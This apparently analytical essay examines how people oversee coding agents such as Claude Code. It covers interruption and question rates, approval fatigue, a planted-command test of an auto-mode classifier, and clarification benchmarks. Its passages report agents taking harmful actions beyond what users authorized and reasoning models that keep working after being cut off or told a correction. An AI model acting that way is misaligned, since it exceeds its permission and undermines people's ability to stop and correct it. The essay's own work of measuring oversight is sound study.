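| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| People | Claude Code users in general | Open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions |
| Turns with a question | 16.4% on the most complex tasks, according to Cosmic | 3.0% to 3.2% of all Claude Code turns |
| Turns with an interruption | 7.1% on the most complex tasks, according to Cosmic; 5% to 9% by experience | 3.5% to 5.2% of all Claude Code turns |
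| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |

Questions outnumber interruptions in only one of the two studies, and one question rate is five times the other. The first difference takes much less to explain. In SWE-chat, the largest possible gap between interruptions and questions is 2.2 percentage points. If Claude Code had asked questions in another 2.3% of turns and the researchers had missed them, questions would outnumber interruptions in every group of sessions.

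#### Questions in ordinary text

The researchers could easily have missed that many. Baumann and colleagues illustrate agent-initiated clarification with a call to the AskUserQuestion tool, and none of their model-assigned labels covers questions in the agent's ordinary replies. The whole collection has 8,601 calls to AskUserQuestion, or 3.8 for every 100 prompts, which is close to the reported rate and so also fits a count of tool calls. They probably did not count a reply that ends with "Which database should I use?"

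Anthropic seems to have counted more broadly. Claude worked out why it had stopped by reading completed turns in context, and a fifth of the stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results. An agent would often request those in plain text ("Can you run this and paste the output?") because the question tool is better suited to choosing between options. Anthropic does not specify which questions its chart includes, so this explanation for the reversed order is an inference, though it is the best-supported one.

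#### Plans and the boundaries of a turn

Reclassifying plans could also reverse the order. Claude Code had just presented a plan in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted in SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues interpret these as cases in which the user redirects the agent before it changes any code. An analyst could reasonably say instead that the agent had stopped for the user's verdict. Removing those cases from the interruption count would cut it from 4.5% to about 3.8% of turns. Counting plans as agent stops would raise the question rate from about 3.1% to about 4.2%, which would put it above the interruption rate. This calculation is rough because it treats calls as if they were turns.

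It is less clear how Anthropic handled plans, but the most common reason for stopping, a choice between approaches, could easily include them.

The two groups also define turns differently, which affects the rate when an agent asks several questions about one request. Anthropic ends a turn at every question. If 3.1 of every 100 turns in SWE-chat contained two questions each, and the rest contained none, Anthropic would count 6.2 questions in 106.2 turns, a rate of 5.8%. If those 3.1 turns contained only one question each, the rate would stay close to 3.1%. The difference in definitions is documented, but neither group has published how often Claude asks more than one question about the same request.

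#### Harder tasks

None of these changes brings SWE-chat's question rate close to 16.4%. Task difficulty might account for much of the remaining gap, since Cosmic's figure covers only the most complex tasks and the 3% covers all tasks, including requests to save a file. Both studies found that question rates varied with the type of work. Anthropic's rate more than doubled from the simplest tasks to the hardest, and SWE-chat's was 2.5 times as high for writing code as for reviewing it.

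The median turn in SWE-chat was also less than half as long as in Anthropic's data. This could mean that SWE-chat's users gave the agent smaller jobs, with fewer occasions to ask for clarification. But nobody has sorted both sets of sessions by difficulty using the same method, so how much of the gap this explains is unknown.

#### Different users

The two groups of people differ. Everyone in SWE-chat chose to install a new tool and publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. The 589 contributors averaged 30 sessions each, so a few people's habits can affect the results. A later Anthropic report on Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, and examined whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work.

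Users' experience doesn't seem to explain why interruptions outnumber questions in SWE-chat. Its contributors are probably experienced, and experienced users interrupt more in Anthropic's data, but SWE-chat's interruption rate of 4.5% is closer to the rate for new users in Anthropic's data.

Precise instructions may help explain why agents ask so few questions, because they leave less to clarify. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker," who gives precise instructions and corrects small details. This explanation is plausible, but neither study compared question rates between precise and vague users.

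#### A changed product

SWE-chat's question rate was stable from January to September, even though Claude Code changed during 2026. A later version might still ask less than the ones Anthropic studied, since the documentation says that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without clarifying questions. But if a new version had cut the rate from something like Anthropic's level, the drop should be visible in SWE-chat's data unless it came near the very beginning. SWE-chat has few sessions from the period Anthropic studied, because Entire launched its tool publicly only on February 10, eight days before Anthropic published. An early drop is therefore possible, but there is no direct evidence of one.

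#### How to settle it

Researchers could test the main explanation with fairly little work because SWE-chat's transcripts are public. A model could read the end of each Claude Code turn and flag the questions that left part of the request waiting for an answer, and a person could check a sample. If the question rate rose above the interruption rate, the counting method would be enough to explain the reversed order. If it stayed near 3%, differences in the tasks or users would have to explain it. Sorting the same turns by difficulty would then show whether the question rate on the hardest ones comes close to 16%.

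The opposite test would count only calls to the question tool in Anthropic's data, and it would need the company's cooperation. There is some precedent, since Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage data.

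## What an interruption rate says about human oversight

Even if every study had found that people interrupt Claude Code in exactly 5% of turns, nobody would know how many of its mistakes people catch. An interruption rate counts the times someone stepped in and leaves out the times someone should have but didn't. A simple formula separates the parts:

r = e × d + b

Here r is the interruption rate, the share of turns that the person interrupts, e is the share of turns with a fault worth stopping, and d is the chance that the person notices such a fault and acts in time. The last term, b, is the share of turns that the person interrupts for other reasons, such as impatience, a change of mind or a false alarm.

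The person fails to stop a fault in e × (1 − d) of all turns. Suppose b is zero. If 5% of turns contain a fault and a developer catches half of them, she interrupts 2.5% of turns and misses a fault in another 2.5%. If 10% of turns contain a fault and she catches a quarter of them, she interrupts 2.5% of turns and misses a fault in 7.5%. Her interruption rate is the same in both cases, but she misses three times as many faults in the second.

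In practice b is well above zero. Of the interruptions that Anthropic examined, 19% belong in b because the person no longer needed the agent or had changed their mind. The 32% that supplied corrections or context mostly belong in e × d, the caught faults. The rest could belong in either term, because one published reason covers both agents that were slow and agents that did too much, and about a third of interruptions fall outside the published reasons. Caught faults could therefore make up anywhere from about a third to four fifths of all interruptions.

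The formula also treats all faults alike. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes, nine of which leave untidy code and one of which deletes a database. Someone who catches any five of them has a d of 50%, whether or not those five include the deletion, the only mistake that does serious harm.

Developers seem to step in more often because an agent is doing the wrong work than because it is about to do something dangerous. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, 51% because it changed more than they had asked for, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Agents may rarely attempt such commands, or developers may rarely notice them. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

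### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Interruptions rise with user experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, which Anthropic attributes to users switching from approving each action to watching the agent work. If Anthropic is right, d has risen.

The same increase could have other causes. The numbers in this table are invented, except that the interruption rates match Anthropic's:

| | Turns with a fault (e) | Chance of catching it (d) | Other interruptions (b) | Interruption rate (r) | Turns with an uncaught fault |
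|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 10% | 30% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Experienced users who watch more closely | 10% | 70% | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Experienced users with harder tasks | 23.3% | 30% | 2% | 9% | 16.3% |
| Experienced users who are less patient | 10% | 30% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Closer watching and harder tasks would both produce a 9% interruption rate, but closer watching would cut the uncaught faults by more than half, while harder tasks would more than double them.

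Harder tasks are a plausible cause of a higher interruption rate because they give the agent more chances to go wrong. Auto-approve can also leave more mistakes for someone to catch during a run. A developer who approves each action might reject the first edit to the wrong file, but with auto-approve the agent may edit six more files before she looks.

Removing approval steps changes where a developer's objections appear in the log. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of 100 turns. Under manual approval, the developer rejects three of the mistakes at permission prompts and catches two more by interrupting. She then turns on auto-approve and, over another 100 turns with 10 serious mistakes, catches four, all by interrupting. Her interruption rate doubles from 2% to 4%, even though she catches four mistakes instead of five.

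The survey gives some support to Anthropic's explanation, since 57% of the developers reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who gave agents more autonomy compensated by taking more care elsewhere. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning, with how often developers approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, more autonomy was associated with more approvals of this kind. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also did not use more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access.

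This is fairly good evidence against the idea that people who delegate more are generally more vigilant. It is not decisive, because a developer might click through the prompts and still watch the agent's output closely. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative.

Human involvement also seems to drop on harder tasks on Anthropic's public API. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that some form of human oversight accompanied 87% of tool calls on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones. Those figures mix people at a keyboard with automated systems that nobody watches, so they can't show whether any one person became less careful.

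The increase from 5% to 9% rules out the worry that experienced users turn on auto-approve and then stop paying attention altogether, because people who never looked would hardly interrupt at all. We don't know whether experienced users catch a larger share of the faults than new users do, because nobody has published e for either group.

### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Experimenters can directly measure the chance of catching a fault by planting the fault themselves. Anthropic reported such a test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) to justify letting a classifier approve most actions by default.

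Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

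The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have added very little here. The testers refused only six of those 116 commands, so using both checks would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

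The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit would explain the drop, but some of it could also come from comparing careful testers early on with hasty ones later. People who click through prompts without reading them reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear.

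Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permission requests, points to the same pattern in research on browser warnings, where repeated exposure can reduce attention, an effect psychologists call habituation.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of reflexive approval. If only one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of prompts. The planted command is much better evidence because everyone who approved it made a mistake.

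Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents and 3% of its individual permission requests. They evidently can object when they have something substantial to judge. But the gap doesn't show that they review plans 13 times as carefully, because a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer might reject a plan because she prefers a different design, but she is unlikely to have a preference about how the agent lists the files in a folder.

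Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Among careful code reviewers, the share was 61%, not much lower than the overall figure. Reading the finished code can't reveal an action that leaves no trace in it, such as an agent opening a file of passwords.

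The 13.6% figure may be a poor estimate of d for ordinary users. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her work. Anthropic also published the test to support a decision about its own product. The published results don't include how often the testers refused safe commands, and a fair comparison of two reviewers needs both kinds of error.

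The classifier's 89% may not carry over to real work either, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The planted-command test suggests that few people are that careful, at least when the project isn't theirs.

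Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

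More importantly for interruption rates, the test measured approval rather than free monitoring. The agent stopped and showed the tester the dangerous command, and the tester had to decide whether to allow it. Someone watching an agent under auto-approve has to be looking at the right moment, spot the bad command among harmless ones and press Escape before it finishes. That should make faults harder to catch, but she also hasn't just answered 50 prompts, and she can save her attention for the parts she considers risky. No published experiment on coding agents has yet compared approval and monitoring directly.

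### Why people stop noticing

Long before coding agents, researchers studied people who supervise machines that are usually right. They use "vigilance" to mean the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, and "automation complacency" to mean the tendency to check a system less because it has been reliable. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related irony, that automating routine work leaves people to supervise but takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails.

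Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested for this with a coding agent. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks that participants had to run before submitting in another two, and passed those checks but contained a hidden defect in the last two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

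In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 65 cases they went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 cases the only extra check was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others they ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realize what the result meant.

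They also usually didn't know when they had missed something. Of the 43 participants' solutions that still contained a hidden defect, 34 came with a confidence rating of four or five out of five. So asking developers whether they supervise their agents carefully is a poor way to estimate d.

The result closest to complacency came after a visible failure. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That single success may have been enough to restore their trust. But the 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

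Experience with agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that hundreds of sessions with Claude Code make people better at catching its mistakes. If experienced users do catch more, it may be because they are better programmers.

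Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who didn't (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), and a larger share of that time not typing. They may have been reading or thinking, but a session log would show very little of this, so the most careful people could easily look idle.

The study tested how people review finished code, so its results can't be used to estimate how often they stop an agent mid-run. Its tasks were also short and had no consequences outside the laboratory. But four of the six tasks contained a fault, a far higher rate than most developers would tolerate from an agent they use every day. If complacency grows with reliability, people should be less alert in ordinary use than they were in the study.

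Complacency would also mean that e and d tend to move together. Suppose an agent makes faults in 10% of turns and its user catches half, so she misses a fault in 5% of turns. A new version halves the faults, so she stops watching. She still misses a fault in 5% of turns, but her interruptions for faults have fallen from 5% of turns to none. Her only gain is that she no longer spends attention on watching the agent. That might be worthwhile if the faults are small and she can undo them, but she would no longer be there to catch a serious one.

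### Whether the agent heeds the interruption

In the formula so far, every interruption works. Pressing Escape in Claude Code usually does, because the software cancels the tool call regardless of what the model does. But a typed correction works only if the model identifies what the correction changes and drops any earlier work that no longer fits.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with agents that use websites. They took 165 tasks on copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map, and rewrote each one so that the agent started with an incomplete or incorrect request. A later message, sent by default at 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run, added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. The agent could succeed only by meeting the final version of the request.

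The test covered six models. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, succeeding in about 55% of tasks, and Mistral Large 3 did worst, at about 23%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message, and agents that hadn't adapted by then usually never did.

In one task, a user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's "From" box, and the agent reported times for the wrong route. An agent can acknowledge a correction and still continue work that the correction has made useless, so a developer who saw only the acknowledgement might reasonably think she had regained control.

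The 55% does not mean that Opus ignored 45% of the messages, because some of the tasks may have been too hard for it even with complete instructions from the start. Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted runs with runs that never received the new information, which shows how much the messages helped. When the messages added requirements, Opus succeeded in 91 tasks with the message and 22 without it. To find out how often an agent fails because it doesn't heed an interruption, researchers would also need to give it the full request at the start and count the tasks it completes then but fails when part of the request arrives late.

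Interruptions rarely did harm. When the interruption added requirements, no model failed more than five tasks that it would have completed without it. Sending several messages usually helped more than sending one, although DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse after a third message than after a second. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Zou and colleagues changed the agent's instructions but never told it to stop. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a stop command. They took models that reason at length before answering, cut off the reasoning and made them answer. On harder problems, some models continued reasoning inside the answer, which became up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they often did this in code comments.

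The researchers also corrected the problem while the model was still reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction arrived late, and a common cause was that the model treated the correction as unreliable and kept working on the original problem. On easier mathematics problems, adding a short note that the user had confirmed the correction removed the difficulty. The tests used single mathematics and programming problems, mostly on openly available models, and no model was taking actions that a user might urgently need to stop. The results justify testing agents for the same failures, but they can't show how often an agent such as Claude Code ignores a correction.

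An agent that ignores corrections can raise the interruption rate. Suppose a developer notices faults in 2.5 of every 100 turns, and the agent follows each correction only half the time. If she repeats each correction until the agent complies, she will interrupt twice per fault on average, or about five times for every 100 original turns. The rate doubles because she has to repeat herself, but someone who saw only the rate might conclude that she had started to supervise twice as closely.

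## Testing whether an agent asks when it should

Clarification requests can prevent some of the mistakes that people would miss, but only if the agent asks at the right times. If it never asks, the user has to find its wrong guesses, but asking about everything wastes her time.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent in the shop example doesn't know which database to use. If it guesses wrong, someone has to undo the work. If it asks, it takes up some of the developer's time whatever she answers. A simple rule compares the two costs:

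ask when p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's guess would be wrong, L is the time it takes to undo a wrong guess and c is the time it takes to answer a question. Suppose undoing the work takes 30 minutes and answering takes 3. If the guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, guessing wastes an average of 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. At 5%, guessing wastes an average of only 1.5 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. But if the work would take 120 minutes to undo, a guess with a 5% chance of being wrong wastes an average of 6 minutes, so the agent should ask.

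The break-even point is c divided by L, which is 10% when L is 30 minutes and 2.5% when L is 120 minutes. So when L is 120 minutes, an agent that is 95% sure of something is still right to ask about it, because its 5% chance of being wrong is above the break-even point.

This way of thinking goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. "Mixed-initiative" describes software in which either the person or the machine can take the next step. Horvitz weighed expected benefits against expected harms to decide when a program should act, ask first or leave the user alone. His main example was LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to schedule meetings. The off-switch game, a later model, applies similar reasoning to whether a machine should let a person turn it off.

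The rule assumes that the person knows the answer, that the agent will use it, and that the agent has no easier way to find out, such as reading the code. The value of c depends on the situation, since a question that takes three minutes at 2 p.m. could hold up the work until morning if the agent asks it at midnight.

The formula doesn't work well for harms that no amount of time can undo, such as publishing customers' home addresses. The rule also leaves out authority. An agent may be certain that the developer wants some old records deleted but not have permission to delete them.

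### What a late correction costs

Nobody has published a good estimate of L in minutes, but *Requirements After the First Edit* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how much code a late requirement undoes. The researchers replayed the agents' edits in 3,553 SWE-chat sessions to see what the code looked like when the user introduced a new requirement. Over the next five edits, the agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own code, versus 29.4 after comparable edits without a new requirement. The blog post *The 2× Rework Tax* describes the study in detail.

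Late requirements therefore roughly doubled the rework (ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). But when the researchers matched the comparison edits more closely, the ratio fell to 1.66 and the interval just included 1, which would mean no difference. Their count of lost lines is also an upper limit, because renaming or reformatting a file can look like deleting code. In a validation sample, only 40% of the lines they had counted as lost had actually been lost.

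They also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence that the timing itself causes rework. Two agents worked on 25 tasks, with one constraint either stated at the start or held back until the second round. In the second round, the agents changed 9.3 lines if the constraint was new and 0.1 if they already knew it. The final code was correct nearly as often when the constraint came late (92.9% compared with 95.0%), and one of the two agents changed fewer lines over both rounds in that case.

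These results suggest that a wrong guess about code often takes the agent little work to fix, because it can rewrite 28 extra lines quickly. Most of L is probably the time the developer spends noticing the problem, explaining it and checking the repair.

The repair can also fail or break something else. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly requested behavior on their first attempt in 77.3% of cases. Of the requirements that already worked, 11.4% failed a later check.

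Developers often report a symptom rather than the rule behind it, which makes repairs harder. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tested agents that learned some requirements only from a user's feedback. After their first submission, the leading models met at most 17.6% of the remaining unstated requirements before the user raised them. Once the user reported a problem, they met between 37% and 59% of the reported requirements by the next submission. The most common failure was to repair the consequence the user had described but leave the underlying rule unmet. In the shop example, "It's blank on mobile" describes a consequence. The developer would have given the agent the rule if it had asked beforehand which devices the page had to support.

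Agents could not have learned every late requirement by asking. Jiang and colleagues attributed 82% of the late requirements they could classify to the user's preferences, and *The 2× Rework Tax* infers that users could almost always have stated these at the start. That inference is too strong, because people often discover what they want as the work takes shape. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined 34 tasks that developers spread over several sessions. Of the roles that the later sessions played, about 37% were adding new behavior, 28% were changing an earlier requirement and 18% were clarifying a condition. An early question would most plausibly have helped with the clarifications.

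### Why the question rate is not enough

An agent that follows the rule will ask more often on some kinds of work than on others, so no single question rate is correct. Even if the agent asks on as many tasks as need input, it may be asking on the wrong ones.

Suppose 30 out of 100 tasks need the developer's input. Agent A asks on exactly those 30. Agent B also asks on 30 tasks, but only 9 of them need input. Both have a question rate of 30%, but B does no better than an agent that picks 30 tasks at random, which would also find 9 on average.

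Agents A and B differ in precision and recall. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that were needed, and recall is the share of needed questions that the agent asked. Agent A scores 100% on both, and agent B scores 30%. Recall is closely related to the catch rate, but the catch rate also counts the times the person stopped the work.

The next table compares the two agents with an agent that always asks and one that never does. It assumes that each question takes 3 minutes, that an agent guesses wrong half the time when it should ask but doesn't, and that each wrong guess wastes 30 minutes.

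| | Tasks with a question | Needed questions asked | Precision | Recall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 90 minutes |
| Agent B | 30 | 9 | 30% | 30% | 405 minutes |
| Always asks | 100 | 30 | 30% | 100% | 300 minutes |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 450 minutes |

Agent B is worse for the developer overall than an agent that asks every time, although it asks less than a third as many questions. Anyone who judged the agents by how rarely they interrupted her would prefer B.

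Like the catch rate, precision and recall depend on knowing which tasks needed input. To know this, researchers take a clear task and remove something important from it.

### Tests on real software problems

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test whose problems human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer summary of each. Agents received either the original or the summary and could question a simulated user, another copy of GPT-4o that had the full text.

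The researchers tried three prompts. The neutral one told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check that it had everything it needed, and the strong one told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows results for five of the six models. The precision and question rates are calculated from the published error rates, assuming that half of the tasks were vague, as the published accuracy figures imply.

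| Model | Prompt | Tasks with a question | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 32% | 56% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 43% | 82% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 58% | 91% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | Neutral | 50% | 69% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 94% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 0% | – |

DeepSeek-v2 asked on more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 under the strong prompt, but with lower recall and precision. Llama asked on nearly every task, so its questions were almost no guide to whether a task was vague. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even though it was one of the strongest coding models in the group.

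When the prompt stressed the importance of asking, Claude Sonnet 4's recall rose from 56% to 82%, and its precision rose too. DeepSeek-v2's recall fell to 6% under the same prompt. A company could therefore change how often its agent asks by rewriting the instructions, but it couldn't assume that the same wording would work for its next model.

These precision figures would be lower in a workplace where most requests are clear. Under the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked for clarification on only 3% of the clear tasks, but its precision would still fall from 96% to 75% if one task in ten needed input.

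Asking improved the work. When the researchers required agents to interact, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many of the vague tasks as it solved with full descriptions. For Llama, the figure was only 54%, partly because its questions were too general to produce useful answers.

The test probably makes vagueness easier to spot than it is in practice, because GPT-4o's summaries left out more code snippets and error messages than people's vague reports usually do. The researchers checked only an agent's first three turns for questions, and they note that a real user may be less cooperative than their simulated one.

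### Why one model can look both good and bad at asking

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well in one test of clarification and badly in another. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 short programming problems by removing the goal, removing technical details or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first reply covered 85% of the key points it needed to clarify. The best of the eleven agents, GPT5-Coder, covered 87%.

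*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed smaller pieces of information from 419 programming problems. For example, one problem requires "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. Each problem had one to three gaps, with an average of 1.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem on average.

The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues encouraged every agent to ask for clarification. Fang and colleagues told models to ask one question if they found an ambiguity and to write the code otherwise. A missing goal is also much easier to notice than a missing rule for breaking ties.

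All 2,250 tasks in Li and colleagues' study were ambiguous, so their results can't support their suggestion that leading models have "largely solved" the problem of detecting ambiguity in standard tasks. An agent that questioned every request could have scored just as well. ClarEval is better evidence about how efficiently agents ask. Over a full conversation, GPT5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing technical details, on average by its first or second message. Qwen2.5-Coder obtained 64% and took longer.

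ClarifyCodeBench shows which gaps models overlook. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning always asked about missing rules for numerical precision, but none asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules, such as how to order two items with the same score. When a problem had two gaps, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. The models seem to have started work once they found one gap, without checking for others.

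Extra reasoning didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked slightly fewer questions with reasoning turned on (0.24 per problem instead of 0.29). GPT-5 was the best of the six models at coding but asked only 0.70 questions per problem. So a model that is better at coding isn't necessarily better at noticing that it lacks information.

### Newer models

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for newer models on the same 419 problems and on 80 clear ones. Each model could ask up to five questions per problem. The paper calculates precision over individual questions rather than tasks, and counts a question as needed only if it matches one of the gaps that the annotators created.

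The table converts their percentages into approximate counts for every 100 questions that a model needed to ask.

| Model | Method | Needed questions asked | Other questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Ordinary prompt | 14 | 55 |
| Grok 4.5 | Ordinary prompt | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary prompt | 15 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ordinary prompt | 32 | 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | ClarifyGPT | 37 | 238 |
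| GPT-5.5 | CONTRA | 37 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | CONTRA | 44 | 31 |

Most of the questions GPT-5.5 asked were needed, but it failed to ask 85% of the questions it should have asked. In a session log, it would look like an agent with good judgement that rarely needs help.

ClarifyGPT and CONTRA are methods for choosing questions. ClarifyGPT has the model write several programs for the same request and asks a question when they behave differently. The programs may differ only because one contains a bug, so ClarifyGPT asks many needless questions.

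CONTRA starts with a possible question and two plausible answers. The model writes three programs for each answer, and CONTRA runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups reliably produce different results, which shows that the answer would affect what the program does. A good engineer asks for a similar reason, but CONTRA needs six programs for each question it tests this way, and it works only when the agent can safely run them.

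The researchers created both CONTRA and the benchmark they tested it on, so an independent test would be useful. They also ran the models with low reasoning effort. In a separate comparison, they ran Claude Code with Qwen3.8-27B, a model from another company. Claude Code scored 9.6% on F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, and CONTRA scored 19.9% with the same model. This comparison provides some evidence about Claude Code's instructions and tools, but very little about how well Claude Code asks for clarification with a Claude model.

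### A claim of good calibration

Edwards and Schuster (2026) report more encouraging results in *Ask or Assume?*. They used one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. This system solved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and they describe it as well calibrated because it saved its questions for more complex issues.

The system asked questions on 68.8% of tasks and solved 76.92% of the tasks on which it didn't ask, according to secondhand figures attributed to the study in connection with the blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026). If these figures describe the same run as the 69.4%, the system solved about 66% of the tasks on which it did ask.

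An agent would have a higher success rate on tasks where it asks no questions if it skipped questions it didn't need, or if it skipped questions on easy tasks whether or not it needed them. The system failed on 23% of the tasks where it asked nothing, and those failures may be due to missed questions or to difficult bugs. Researchers could find out which by giving it the missing information on those tasks and seeing how many more it solves.

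When Fang and colleagues tried the Ask-or-Assume method on their own problems, its average precision across four models was 33% and its average recall was 24%. This suggests that a method that leads agents to ask at the right time on one kind of task may not do so on another. The result doesn't refute the original study, because these problems were short puzzles with small deletions.

A team could build a similar test for its own agent from past tasks whose full requirements it now knows. It would remove an important detail from some of the tasks and leave the rest unchanged. The agent should run under the settings people use every day. If those settings include Claude Code's auto mode, which discourages clarifying questions, a test without it would probably overstate recall.

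### Setting a threshold for asking

An agent needs an estimate of p to follow the p × L rule. One way to get it is to have the model rate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to rate, from 0 to 1, how much the request leaves open, and requires it to ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice.

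The threshold alone doesn't guarantee anything, because a model may give a rating of 0.2 to requests that it misreads half the time. Someone has to compare its ratings with what happened. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) does this with a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help.

In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot then needs a cutoff score below which it can safely rule out an action.

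The researchers first collect practice tasks for which they know the right action, and record the score the model gave that action. They also choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. With N practice tasks, they set the threshold so that the right action passes in at least (N + 1) × (1 − ε) of them. For 99 tasks and a failure rate of 10%, the right action must pass in at least 90.

Suppose this gives a threshold of 0.30. On a new task, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.30. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.40, both remain and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85 and the metal bowl 0.10, only one remains and the robot goes ahead.

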